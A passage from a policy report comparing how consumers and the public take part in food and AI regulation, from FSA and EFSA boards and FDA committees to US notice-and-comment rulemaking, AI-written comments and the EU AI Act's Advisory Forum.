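This time consumers took part and the affected industry did not, the reverse of the usual worry about capture, but the result was no better. The two estimates differed over how much infection processing removed. Nobody had measured this, but the skin makers knew how processing worked in practice. The makers had two weeks to comment on the group's report, although government guidance recommended at least 12 weeks, and board members received their reply only a day or two before the meeting. A regulator that wants to resist information capture still needs the industry's information and someone who can check it.

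Rothstein drew on documents, public meetings and interviews with officials, scientists, businesses and consumer representatives. The FSA's board declined to be interviewed, but the agency's deputy chief executive responded in writing to a draft. The agency maintained that the farming and meat representatives had given the skin makers a way to be heard.

The FSA used a more careful procedure to review another BSE measure, the ban on eating cattle more than 30 months old. According to the Royal Society's *Social science insights for risk assessment*, an independent party assessed the risk, the government's expert committee on BSE checked the work, and a stakeholder group then weighed the costs and advised the board. In the sausage case, the FSA had never asked that expert committee for a formal opinion. The government replaced the cattle ban with testing in 2005. The better procedure made it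 easier for consumer members to trust the figures, but the case does not show that those members altered the outcome.

### What became of the Consumer Committee

The FSA also wanted regular advice from consumers. Just Food reported that the agency advertised in the national press for people who understood consumers' needs, particularly those of ethnic minorities and people on low incomes. Six of the 12 places on its consumer committee went to people chosen by open competition, and the main consumer organisations nominated the other six, according to Hansard (2003), the record of the UK Parliament. Letting bodies such as the National Consumer Council and the Consumers' Association nominate members made it harder for the agency to choose only friendly critics. In the same year, a minister told Parliament that every expert committee advising the FSA had at least one consumer representative (Hansard,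 2003).

The FSA later disbanded the Consumer Committee. Rothstein examined it in a 2007 article, *Talking Shops or Talking Turkey?*, and summarised his wider research on the agency in a booklet from CARR, a risk regulation research centre at the London School of Economics. He compared the committee with one-off consultations and formal stakeholder groups to find out what each contributed to the FSA's decisions and why.

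Consumer advice was most useful to officials when it supplied something they needed and recognised as evidence. Committee members and officials could disagree about what qualified. A member might offer knowledge of how poorer families shop, for example, when an official wanted a representative survey. They could also disagree about whether a dozen people represented consumers at all.

Even when officials accepted advice, they had to weigh it against cost, trade law and other pressures. The FSA also had no agreed standard for what consumers' interests were. A ban protects consumers from a risk and a warning label leaves them free to take it, so the agency could present either as putting consumers first. The committee therefore had no firm basis for saying that the FSA had ignored consumers. The people Wei and colleagues interviewed also had no agreed account of the public interest in AI.

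Rothstein found that participation worked better when everyone agreed on its purpose. An agency may want evidence about public attitudes, or it may want influential people to support its policies. An opinion poll can provide that evidence, but it may annoy the consumer organisations whose support the agency wants.

These findings come from case studies of one agency, so they can explain how advice got lost but not how often this happened. Rothstein (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *Domesticating participation*, using four examples from the late 1990s onwards. Participation had an effect when it fitted the FSA's established ways of working, but when it challenged them, officials tended to organise it so that it posed little threat.

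The FSA's public dialogue on genetically modified food shows how such an exercise can break down. STEPS Centre's *The Limits of Sound Science* criticises how the agency handled the steering group. Two of the group's members resigned in 2010, and the government dropped the dialogue later that year.

In January 2008 the FSA appointed an Advisory Committee on Consumer Engagement to review how the agency researched and consulted consumers, and to suggest improvements. Unlike the old committee, which had members who represented consumers, the new one was made up of people who knew about consumers. They included a former senior employee of the supermarket chain Sainsbury's and a marketing consultant, according to Daily Research News Online.

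The FSA still relies mainly on this kind of expertise. In *The Consumer Interest in the Food System*, Patel (2016) asked the board where to focus its "consumer insight" work. The agency's Advisory Committee for Social Science (ACSS) lists a chair and nine other members, all independent. Its *Working Group Proposition Paper Wider Consumer Interests* proposed a group to help the FSA gather evidence on what people want from food beyond safety. That group was active in August 2026, according to the FSA's *Update on the work of other advisory committees* (2026).

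A good survey reaches thousands of people who would never apply for a seat on a consumer committee, and nobody can fill it with allies. But the Food Standards Agency writes the questions and interprets the answers, and respondents will not be at the next meeting to object if the agency ignores them.

The independence of the remaining advisers matters more once consumers have no committee of their own. Food Safety News' *Study shines light on conflicts of interest in UK food policy* (2023) reports that the share of FSA board members declaring a conflict of interest peaked in 2008 and then fell. The rules on what to declare changed over the same period, so the fall may not mean that members had fewer ties to industry.

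### One seat on a board of 35

In the European Union, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses whether a pesticide, additive or other product is safe, and the Commission and the member states decide whether to allow it. A consumer representative at EFSA therefore has no direct part in that decision.

According to TeknoScienze, EFSA's board used to have one member from the Commission and 14 who did not represent any government, organisation or sector. The law reserved four of those 14 places for people with a background in consumer groups or other food interests. Corporate Europe Observatory (2011), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that four members had ties to the food industry. One ran the German food industry's lobby group, and another directed the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute, which food companies fund.

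EFSA replied that the law required some members to have such backgrounds, and that people from consumer organisations held two of the four reserved places. This was a fair answer for the German lobbyist and a farmers' representative, who held the other two reserved places. It did not apply to the other two people named in the complaint, who held none.

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Transparency Regulation, replaced the previous board of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in mid-2022. The board now has 27 members from national governments, two from the European Commission, two from the European Parliament and four from outside groups. Under EFSA's published rules, consumer, environmental, farmers' and industry organisations each have one of those four seats.

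The reform guaranteed consumers a seat on EFSA's management board but reduced their share of the votes. In 2011, two of the board's 15 members came from consumer organisations, and now one of 35 does. Some government members may also take the consumer's side. Austria's member, for example, runs a division for consumer policy and health, according to EFSA's *Management Board members*, but still answers to a ministry.

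Consumer organisations do not make the final choice of their representative. After consulting the Parliament, the Council, which consists of national governments, appoints the four outside members from the Commission's list of candidates. *Council Decision of 14 April 2025 appointing a member* (Council of the European Union, 2025) followed this procedure. The regulation also requires board members to act independently in the public interest, so the consumer member is supposed to be both a representative and a neutral trustee.

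The board sets EFSA's budget and work programme and appoints its director and the scientists on its panels, but it does not write or approve scientific opinions. The appointments are probably the consumer member's best chance to affect the science, though a majority needs 18 votes. Many of the concerns about industry ties also arise from these appointments. EFSA adopted a new independence policy in 2017, but a study for the European Parliament (2023) still reviewed several concerns from EU institutions, along with the conflicts of interest reported between 2018 and 2022.

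### Publishing the companies' studies

The Transparency Regulation's other changes may help consumers more than the board seat does. A company that wants approval for a product usually pays for the safety studies. For applications made since 27 March 2021, EFSA must publish those studies early in its review, leaving out only what it accepts as confidential. It then asks the public whether other relevant studies exist. Companies must also notify EFSA when they commission a study, which makes it harder to hide unfavorable results.

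Tripartism does nothing about facts that a firm keeps from the regulator. The duty to notify EFSA of studies helps with this, because the agency learns that a study exists before anyone knows the result.

Publication does not make participation equal. Anyone may read a file of toxicology studies, but few consumer groups employ a toxicologist, while a company has staff who already know the file. Wagner described the same problem at EPA. The regulation does not pay anyone to read the studies. A university scientist or a rival company may read some of them, but neither has a duty to look after consumers.

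Public pressure helped bring about the regulation but did not win a ban on the weedkiller glyphosate. In October 2017 campaigners presented the Commission with a petition, signed by 1,070,865 people, that called for a ban and objected to approvals based on unpublished industry studies. The Commission proposed the new transparency rules in April 2018, in response to this and other criticism. However, the EU renewed glyphosate's approval for five years in 2017 and for another ten in 2023.

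The petitioners therefore changed the procedure but did not get the decision they wanted on glyphosate. They may have been wrong about the chemical, since EFSA's 2023 review found no critical concern that would block approval. The second renewal is also a poor test of whether publishing studies changes results, because the companies applied for it before the new rules took effect.

### Who votes at the FDA

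An FDA advisory committee usually has nine standing members chosen for their expertise, and most committees also have a consumer representative and an industry representative, according to FDA. FDA's *Advisory Committee Membership Types* explains that industry representatives do not vote. Consumer representatives vote on only some committees. The law bars both representatives from voting on the panels that review medical devices.

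Under the federal rules reproduced by FindLaw, non-voting members can join the discussion but vote only on procedural matters, such as minutes and meeting dates. An industry member may see trade secrets only after being appointed a special government employee, and therefore subject to federal ethics rules. This requirement makes it harder for a company to use the seat to study a competitor's product.

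Consumer organisations help choose who represents them at the FDA. FDA (2025) invited groups to take part in the selection and allowed candidates to nominate themselves or be nominated by an organisation. The agency draws up a shortlist, and the participating groups vote on it. This is closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite wanted than EFSA's method is, because the groups represented make the final choice, though only from names the agency has approved.

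The system depends on suitable people coming forward. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests* reports that public-interest groups at an FDA listening session said many consumer seats were empty or held by people with ties to universities, industry or patient groups. Patient and consumer groups may want different things. People with a serious illness may accept a risky drug because they have few alternatives, while a consumer group may worry more about paying for one that does not work.

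Researchers have studied how committee members vote, but mostly to find out whether money influences them. A 2006 Public Citizen study of drug committees found that excluding members with conflicts of interest would have made most votes less favourable to the drug under review, but would not have changed which side won. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) used data on 1,379 members and found that those with financial ties only to the company behind the drug were biased in its favour, while those who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias.

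These results concern members in general, so they do not show whether consumer representatives vote differently from the scientists they serve with. With about one vote in ten, a consumer representative can decide only close votes, and has more effect by persuading two colleagues than by merely voting against them.

Even when a committee votes the way consumer advocates want, the agency may not follow it. In November 2020 an FDA committee considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Ten of the 11 voting members said that the one successful trial was not adequate evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The consumer group Public Citizen also opposed approval. FDA approved the drug in June 2021, based on the drug's effect on a protein in the brain, and three committee members resigned in protest. The committee could only advise, and consumer groups would have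 found it hard to sue. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed in another drug case that a group does not have standing to sue just because it opposes an FDA decision.

Members of the public can also speak at committee hearings, but those who do are not representative. Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* (2025) reports research finding that speakers overwhelmingly supported approval and that nearly half reported some conflict of interest. Many may sincerely want a treatment, so a conflict does not make their testimony false. Still, public hearings do little for consumers if most speakers support the drug. GAO also found that FDA did not publish how it decides whether an invited speaker has a conflict.

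In April 2025, FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced that industry representatives would no longer serve on the committees. Serebrov (2025), in *Clarification*, reported that this might change little on the drug and device committees, where non-voting industry members were still possible. Removing these non-voting members would not change the vote count, but it could deprive a committee of someone who can correct a factual error about how companies work, as the missing sausage-skin makers might have done in Britain.

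### Closing the food committees

The FDA's consumer representatives no longer have a committee devoted to food. The agency set up its Food Advisory Committee in 1992 and ended it in December 2017, saying it had not met since 2015 and was no longer worth the cost. The nutrition researcher Marion Nestle was one of four consumer representatives among about 30 members in its first two years. Voting together, the four would have needed about a dozen other members for a majority.

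FDA said it would get advice from its other committees, individual experts and public consultation. In *FDA discontinues independent food advisory committee*, the consumer group CSPI objected that many members of the agency's general science board lacked expertise in food, and pointed out that FDA had kept 18 committees on human drugs. FDA was also partly responsible for the circumstances it cited for closing the food committee, since the agency decides when its committees meet.

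The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which inspects meat and poultry, closed two more committees in 2025. One had advised on microbes in food since 1988, and the other on meat and poultry inspection since 1971. USDA told members on 6 March, according to Food Safety News' *President Trump eliminates two key food safety committees* (2025). Public Citizen had failed in court in 1989 to overturn the membership of the food-microbe committee, but consumer advocates now defended the committee's existence. Consumer Reports, which tests products and campaigns for consumers, called the closures "very alarming", according to Food Safety Magazine's *Key Federal Food Safety Advisory Committees, NACMCF and NACMPI, Have Been Terminated*.

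USDA linked its decision to close two food safety committees to President Trump's order to shrink the federal bureaucracy. The saving was small, since the committees' combined budget was about $300,000 a year, mostly for staff support and travel (Vishnu Priya N, 2025, *USDA closes down two food safety committees*). A letter released by Senator Blumenthal's office (2025) contrasted the closures with two recent outbreaks, in which contaminated meat had killed ten people and frozen shakes had killed twelve. The letter does not show that either committee would have prevented those deaths.

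The closures also united groups that often disagree. Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates and Food Industry Ask USDA to Reinstate Food Safety Advisory* (2025) describes a joint letter in which consumer, public health and industry groups asked the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, to reconsider. Industry's support suggests companies valued the scientific advice, or at least a predictable place to discuss it with regulators. But committee members had no fixed right to keep advising, and consumers and companies could do little more than ask the secretary to reverse the decision.

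## Written public comments on US rules, including AI rules

Consumers who lose their seats when an agency closes a committee can still comment on the agency's proposed rules. Before a US agency issues a binding rule, it must usually publish a draft and let anyone send written comments, a procedure called notice and comment. It is the most open form of participation in US regulation, and the one researchers have studied most.

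### From proposal to court

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the basic steps, and the courts have added to them:

1. The agency publishes a proposed rule.
2. It opens a docket, a public file that is usually on the website regulations.gov. Anyone may send facts, opinions or arguments until a deadline.
3. The agency considers the comments and decides whether to change its draft.
4. It publishes the final rule with its reasons, including answers to the significant comments.
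5. People or companies with standing can challenge the rule, and a court can overturn it if the agency ignored important comments or reasoned badly.

Comments have force mainly because agencies must answer the significant ones. Levin (2025) explains that courts long treated this duty as part of deciding whether a rule was arbitrary. In 2015 the Supreme Court described it for the first time as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act. Agencies have to answer the arguments in comments, but Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to read and answer comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot* that the act does not require an agency to consider how many comments it received.

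Notice and comment does well on the four questions about tokenism, at least formally. Anyone can read the docket and comment before the final decision, the agency must answer significant points, and some commenters can sue. But to sue, commenters must prove standing, while the law gives many utility advocates a right to appeal. The agency has also made many of its choices before it publishes a draft. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) cites research finding that organised commenters had extensive influence before and during the comment period.

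The procedure can be slow. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives the example of EPA's 2024 limit on fine particles. EPA took three years to change one number, had to process 700,000 comments, and wrote a 200-page explanation. Governments sometimes try to avoid the procedure altogether. *Eliminating Public Comments*, an article from CASSE, a group that campaigns for a steady-state economy, describes a Trump administration memo directing agencies to repeal some rules without notice or comment.

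### Who comments

By Marcum and Paine's count, Regulations.gov published about 46,000 comments a year on rules from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Most of the growth came from a few dockets with very large responses. Many other rules receive no comments from individual citizens or from labour, consumer or environmental groups, according to Rossi and Stack (2023).

*Public Pressure*, a study of why some draft rules attract so many comments, found that 100 organisations had mobilised more than 80% of comments. Most of these organisations lobby in the same public-interest coalitions. Public-interest groups therefore generate many comments on a few rules and are absent from many others, as Olson's theory of collective action would predict.

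### Do comments change rules?

Early studies found little evidence that businesses had an advantage. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites two of them, by Marissa Golden in 1998 and by David Nixon and colleagues in 2002. But in their 2006 article *A Bias Towards Business?*, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that business commenters, but not others, influenced the content of final rules, according to *Who Gets Heeded* (Fan and Yao, 2026).

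The Yackees' result is a reason to worry about capture, but it does not show capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. Businesses may have sent better evidence, and changing a rule in their favour does not necessarily go against the public interest.

In the 2026 article *Hearing, Not Heeding*, Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, tracking separately whether agencies mentioned a comment and whether they changed the binding text. About two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change. Tran and colleagues report that agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

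A citation is a poor measure of influence for the same reason. If a trade association with good lawyers argues that a rule exceeds the agency's powers, the agency has good reason to cite the comment and explain at length why it is wrong, because a judge may later ask whether it considered the point. The rule stays the same. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen*, an older study of economically important rules, found that agencies gave their most detailed answers to comments on a rule's legal basis but rarely changed policy because of them. Agencies made some change on 42% of the issues that commenters raised, and did so more often when a commenter only wanted clearer wording.

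Even when a change follows a comment, the comment may not have caused it. Agencies also revise drafts because of White House review, threatened lawsuits or their own second thoughts. Fan and Yao show how much this matters. They used AI to split EPA's proposed rules into individual obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and to match comments to each one. They found comments on only 684 of the 12,243 obligations in 29 rulemakings.

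EPA revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters addressed and 51.5% of the rest. Even if it had revised all 684 obligations with comments, about nine in ten of its revisions would have been to obligations no one had commented on. Obligations with at least one opponent were no more likely to change than those with at least one supporter. Fan and Yao could not tell whether heavily discussed obligations changed more often than others in the same rulemaking.

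They did not measure how many relevant comments the matching missed, they chose rulemakings that attracted unusual attention, and their count of revisions includes small edits. Still, a researcher who saw only the comments and the final rule could easily credit commenters with changes that EPA would have made anyway.

Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, are more optimistic. They collected 42.3 million comments from 44 agencies and used AI to compare them with the final rules. The final text used wording from 10.8% of the comments that matched a provision the agency had modified, and from 26% of those that matched a provision it had added. People who checked a sample of these cases agreed with 80% of them.

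These percentages leave out comments on provisions that the agency did not change, so they don't measure how likely a typical comment is to succeed. Several commenters may also have asked for the same wording. Still, the results are good evidence that agencies use some of the comments they receive.

Influence can also be invisible in the text. A group that likes a proposal gets what it wants if the agency keeps it, and a company that persuades officials before they publish a draft may not need to comment.

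### Useful comments and mass campaigns

Rachel Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former EPA regulators in 2024 and found that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, according to Tran and colleagues. People may misremember what persuaded them, but the finding fits regulators' legal duty to consider comments, since a new fact is harder to dismiss than an opinion. In *Why Comment*, Kinnard (2026) similarly found that when members of Congress sent comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission, it responded more to high-quality comments than to powerful members. Kinnard measured responses by citations, so the result shows which comments the commission answered but not whether they changed a rule.

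Mass comment campaigns do poorly by this standard. According to Tran and colleagues, Steven Balla and colleagues found in 2022 that such campaigns had little measurable influence on final rules. An agency can answer ten thousand copies of a letter with one response because they all make the same argument. Holm and Goodwin found that individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while organised interests sent very long comments that seemed intended for use in later lawsuits.

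Public-interest groups therefore put much of their effort into the kind of comment that officials find least useful. They may have good reasons: a campaign can recruit members, and it may work indirectly by getting the attention of the politicians who oversee the agency, a possibility that *Policy Influence* investigates. But a group that wants to change a particular clause would probably do better with one well-documented comment, which most of these groups lack the expertise to write.

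### Who supplies the evidence on AI

Tran and colleagues tested whether companies' comments contain the most evidence, as might be expected if companies control the information regulators receive about AI. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for AI terms and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. Some were proposed rules, and others were requests for information, in which an agency asks for views without proposing anything.

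The dockets held 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, along with duplicates and files they couldn't read, which left 2,664. They then had an AI model extract every source cited in the comments. To check the model, they marked the citations in 101 documents by hand. The model found 81–90% of those citations, and about 80% of what it extracted was correct. Finally, they sorted the commenters into six groups and the sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites.

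Long comments cite more sources, so Tran and colleagues compared the groups at equal length. They also allowed for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented more than once. The figures in the last column below are their ratios multiplied by their estimate of about four citations in a business comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations compared with businesses, at equal length | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
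|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 times | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 0.62 times | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites, which can be anything from technical reports to company blogs. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

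That conclusion is reasonable but covers only part of the problem. Wagner worried about how much material companies send in total, and comparing comments of equal length leaves out any advantage from writing more. By Tran and colleagues' estimates, a business comment only has to be twice as long as a university's to cite as many sources. Trade associations also often speak for companies, and they cited legal and government sources two to three times as often as businesses did. Some firms may be leaving it to their associations to cite these sources.

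Companies can also capture information by withholding it, as Wei and colleagues' interviewees described. If an AI developer never mentions its internal test results, a count of citations won't include them. Sparse evidence from businesses could therefore mean either that they had little to say or that they were withholding the most useful facts.

Self-citation was common in every type of organisation. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, but only 38 made 55% of these citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations and ten were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities, though the business figure comes from only 117 citations. A regulator that wants to know whose evidence it is reading should check individual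 organisations, because the type of commenter does not reliably show this.

The study measures the evidence commenters supplied, not whether regulators used it. Many of the dockets have not produced a rule, so Tran and colleagues had no outcome to compare with those comments. They counted only cited sources as evidence, which would exclude a worker's account of losing a job to AI.

Excluding short comments also matters because individuals wrote about 80% of those removed. Tran and colleagues reproduce two of the near-identical letters they excluded, one from an animation artist and one from a small-business owner with clients in the entertainment industry. Both objected that AI developers had trained their systems on people's work without consent or payment. A regulator can learn from these letters who is being harmed and how, even though they cite nothing and repeat a template.

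A more basic problem is that the duty to answer significant comments applies to rulemaking, not to requests for information. An agency can generally ignore the replies to such a request, and without a rule there is usually nothing to challenge in court. Much of the public's written input on federal AI policy is therefore only consultation, without the legal protection given to comments on proposed rules.

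### Comments written by AI

AI makes it easy to produce comments in bulk, but fake comments predate AI. The Federal Communications Commission received more than 20 million comments on its proposals about whether internet providers must treat all traffic equally, known as net neutrality. Marcum and Paine say these came largely from a bot scheme.

In June 2025, the air regulator for Los Angeles and nearby counties considered rules that would impose fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its staff estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. More than 20,000 opposing comments arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy, and the board rejected the rules seven to five. Staff had contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them, according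 to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. Five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were false, and nobody outside the campaign knows how it used AI. Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But the campaign's organiser said almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned of a legal challenge. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that California lawmakers have since asked the state's attorney general to investigate. Some of the board's members hold elected office, so they may care more about apparent public opinion than officials at a federal agency would.

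Large numbers of varied comments could be harder for federal agencies to handle than large numbers of identical ones. Staff can group identical letters and answer them together. EPA, for example, posts one letter to represent thousands of copies. AI can give every letter different wording and a slightly different argument, so staff have to check each one for significant new points. Flooding a regulator with technical material once took a company's engineers and lawyers, but with AI it may soon take very little effort.

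AI could also help the groups that Wagner thought could not keep up. Fan and Yao suggest that civil society organisations use tools like theirs to find the deadlines, exemptions and reporting duties that matter most to their members. A small consumer group could then comment on a specific clause, and officials say they value comments of that kind.

However, a group that lets AI choose its arguments may end up expressing another group's views. Spangher and colleagues asked several models to comment on proposed rules from 558 dockets and compared their comments with people's. Only 18–30% of the models' claims matched a human one. Where a model and a person addressed the same point, most models' claims agreed most with those from government or industry and least with those from labour unions. Only 5% of one model's claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of people's.

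The most advanced model tested was GPT-5, which newer models have surpassed, so current systems may do better. The tests also didn't give the models a client's position to argue. Instructions to write as a particular kind of commenter helped only a little, but a union that supplied its own evidence and demands would give a model much more material.

### Proposed safeguards

The simplest safeguard is an accurate count of comments. Until September 2026, regulations.gov let anyone who attached a file to a comment state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and added that number to the total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one docket and raised its count from 310 to more than a million. The government has since removed this option but has not corrected the old totals. Reporters had written that a proposal on federal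 grants received 500,000 comments, when the true number was a little over 164,000. The count has no legal weight, but it affects news coverage and perhaps politicians.

Detecting AI-written text is less promising. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites research showing that detectors struggle with paraphrased or translated text and can wrongly flag some groups of writers more than others. An agency that discarded comments flagged as AI-written could exclude real people and ignore sound arguments, which deserve an answer whoever wrote them.

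Identity matters more when a comment claims to show public support or describes personal experience. An agency could ask senders to confirm such comments by email before it accepts them. This would have caught some of the false names in California, but it would also exclude people who never check their email. Disclosure laws help less. California's 2019 law requires automated accounts to disclose that they are bots when they try to influence people about politics or sales, but it doesn't mention AI, and it may not cover a letter emailed under a real person's name.

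Spangher and colleagues count at least seven federal agencies that use AI to help analyse comments. This may be the only practical way to handle very large numbers of comments, but if the software misses an unusual argument, its author could go without an answer. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, tests and updates, and that courts give more deference to agencies that audit their systems. A useful audit of comment-analysis software would have people read a random sample of comments and check whether the software missed any significant points, especially from groups that rarely comment. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, asked for public input in October 2026 on how agencies process comments.

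Commenters would not learn from any of these measures whether they had changed anything. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for agencies to state, with each proposed and final rule, how public participation affected it. Fan and Yao propose that agencies report their responses for each obligation. An agency might exaggerate how much it listened, but outsiders could check its account against the proposed and final rules.

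## The EU AI Act's Advisory Forum and Scientific Panel

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, set up two permanent groups of outside advisers, whereas people who comment on a US rule have no further role once the agency has answered them. The Advisory Forum brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, but it has weaker powers than the Scientific Panel. The panel's 60 experts serve in a personal capacity and may not work for an AI developer.

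The Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel both advise the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The Forum also advises the AI Board, where the member states' governments meet.

### What the law gives the Forum

The European Commission's *Article 67* page reproduces the provision that created the Forum. Its main terms are these:

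- The Commission appoints the members, who must have recognised expertise in AI, for two-year terms that it can extend.
- The membership must be balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests and, among the commercial members, between small or medium-sized firms and others.
- Five bodies are permanent members: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity, and the three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.
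- The Forum meets at least twice a year and may set up subgroups.
- It may prepare opinions and recommendations at the request of the Commission or the AI Board.
- It must write a public report on its activities every year.

The words "at the request" are the tightest limit on the Forum. Members who notice a problem can discuss it among themselves, but Article 67 does not empower them to issue an opinion that nobody requested. It also doesn't oblige the Commission to answer the opinions it does request, whereas the EPA has a duty to answer its clean-air committee.

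According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), the Commission must consult the Forum, among others, in two cases: when it prepares a request for a technical standard, and when it drafts "common specifications", the rules it can write itself where suitable standards are missing. Standards and common specifications matter because they turn the Act's general duties into detailed instructions for companies. But consultation on a request happens before anyone has written the standard. The standards organisations that receive the request also have permanent seats on the Forum, so they can advise the Commission on what it asks them to do.

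### A late start

Applications for both groups closed in September 2025. By April 2026 the Commission had still not named any members of the Forum, and 30 organisations and five individuals complained to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office. The signatories included Amnesty International and the European consumer organisation BEUC. In their letter, published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026), they said that the AI Office had not given them enough information despite several requests, and that many civil society groups had uncertain funding and needed a timetable to plan their budgets and staff.

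| Date | The Forum | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Applications close | |
| October 2025 – March 2026 | | AI Board meets three times |
| 29 April 2026 | Civil society groups protest at the delay | |
| 13 May 2026 | | Member states confirm a deal to amend the Act |
| 1 June 2026 | Commission names 174 members from more than 700 applicants | |
| 11 June 2026 | | AI Board meets again |
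| 19 June 2026 | First meeting | |
| 2 August 2026 | | AI Office begins enforcement |
| 16 November 2026 | Second meeting | |

The European Commission lists eight meetings of the AI Board, where member governments are represented, between September 2024 and the Forum's first meeting. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) lists work that went ahead without the Forum in the first half of 2026, including the amendment to the Act and guidelines on banned uses of AI and on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The code of practice for general-purpose models also predates the Forum.

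The amendment is the clearest example because it concerned standards, where the Forum's rights are strongest. According to the Council of the European Union, the Commission had proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other tools, and extending some concessions for small firms to slightly larger ones. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that member states confirmed the agreed text 19 days before the Commission named the Forum's members.

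An earlier Forum might not have changed the result. Article 67 gives it no right to a say on amendments, which the Parliament and the member states decide. Public-interest groups could still lobby, and in their letter they welcomed the AI Office's occasional consultations. But they had no regular setting in which to hear companies' arguments and reply to them. They wrote that discussions took place mainly between the AI Office and the AI Board, which favoured groups with contacts in Brussels.

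The Scientific Panel was delayed just as long, so the delay is not evidence that the Commission was trying to keep public-interest groups out. But it meant those groups could not advise until officials had settled much of the framework.

### Is the Forum balanced?

ECNL counts 36 organisations registered as non-profit among the 174 members, or 21%, and concludes that only a fifth of the seats go to groups focused on rights and the public interest. This is a larger share than consumers have on EFSA's board or a typical FDA committee. But consumer representatives on those bodies vote on a budget, on appointments or on whether a drug works, while the Forum only gives advice.

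ECNL's count does not show that the Commission broke the law. Article 67 requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and most universities presumably belong on the non-commercial side. An even split of the 174 seats would need 87 non-commercial members, made up of ECNL's 36 and another 51 from universities, public bodies and similar institutions. FRA (2026), the EU's fundamental rights agency, counts the five permanent members separately from the 174, but including them would change this calculation only slightly.

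The European Commission publishes the Forum's membership in its register of expert groups, but the register's broad classes may not be enough to show whether the membership is balanced. When the Commission recruited an earlier group of AI experts in 2018, it put universities, companies, consumer organisations and trade unions in the same class, "Type C". Anyone checking the Forum's balance has to look at what each organisation does and whom it represents. Checking for non-profit status is not enough either, since a trade association can be non-profit and still represent companies.

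Article 67 also sets no ratio, so a Forum with somewhat more commercial than non-commercial members could still be lawful. The reasoning that defeated Young and Cox in the US would be harder to apply to the Forum, because Article 67 requires a balance of interests, not just of scientific fields. A court would still have to decide how unequal the two sides can be.

A more basic weakness of the legal test is that it treats universities and public-interest groups as one side. A university engineer may know a lot about how a hiring system works without representing the people it rejects. A Forum with 87 companies, 51 universities and 36 public-interest groups would be balanced between commercial and non-commercial members, yet companies would outnumber public-interest groups by more than two to one.

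Commercial members have different interests. A small company that builds its product on another firm's model has good reason to want honest information about the model's faults, so it could be the kind of commercial ally that Ayres and Braithwaite were willing to accept.

The Commission also chooses which organisations join the Forum, and it accepted about one applicant in four. Member organisations appoint their own representatives, as the digital policy group Open Future (2026) did with Zuzanna Warso. The requirement for recognised expertise in AI probably favours specialist digital rights groups over, for example, a tenants' association whose members have trouble with automated screening. Britain's Food Standards Agency gave up more control when it let consumer organisations nominate half of its Consumer Committee.

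### Two co-chairs and an open question about voting

Members elected two co-chairs at the November meeting. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, which had signed the April letter, represents the non-commercial members. Catarina Santos Nunes, an executive at the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata, represents the commercial members. They serve for two years and can stand for re-election once.

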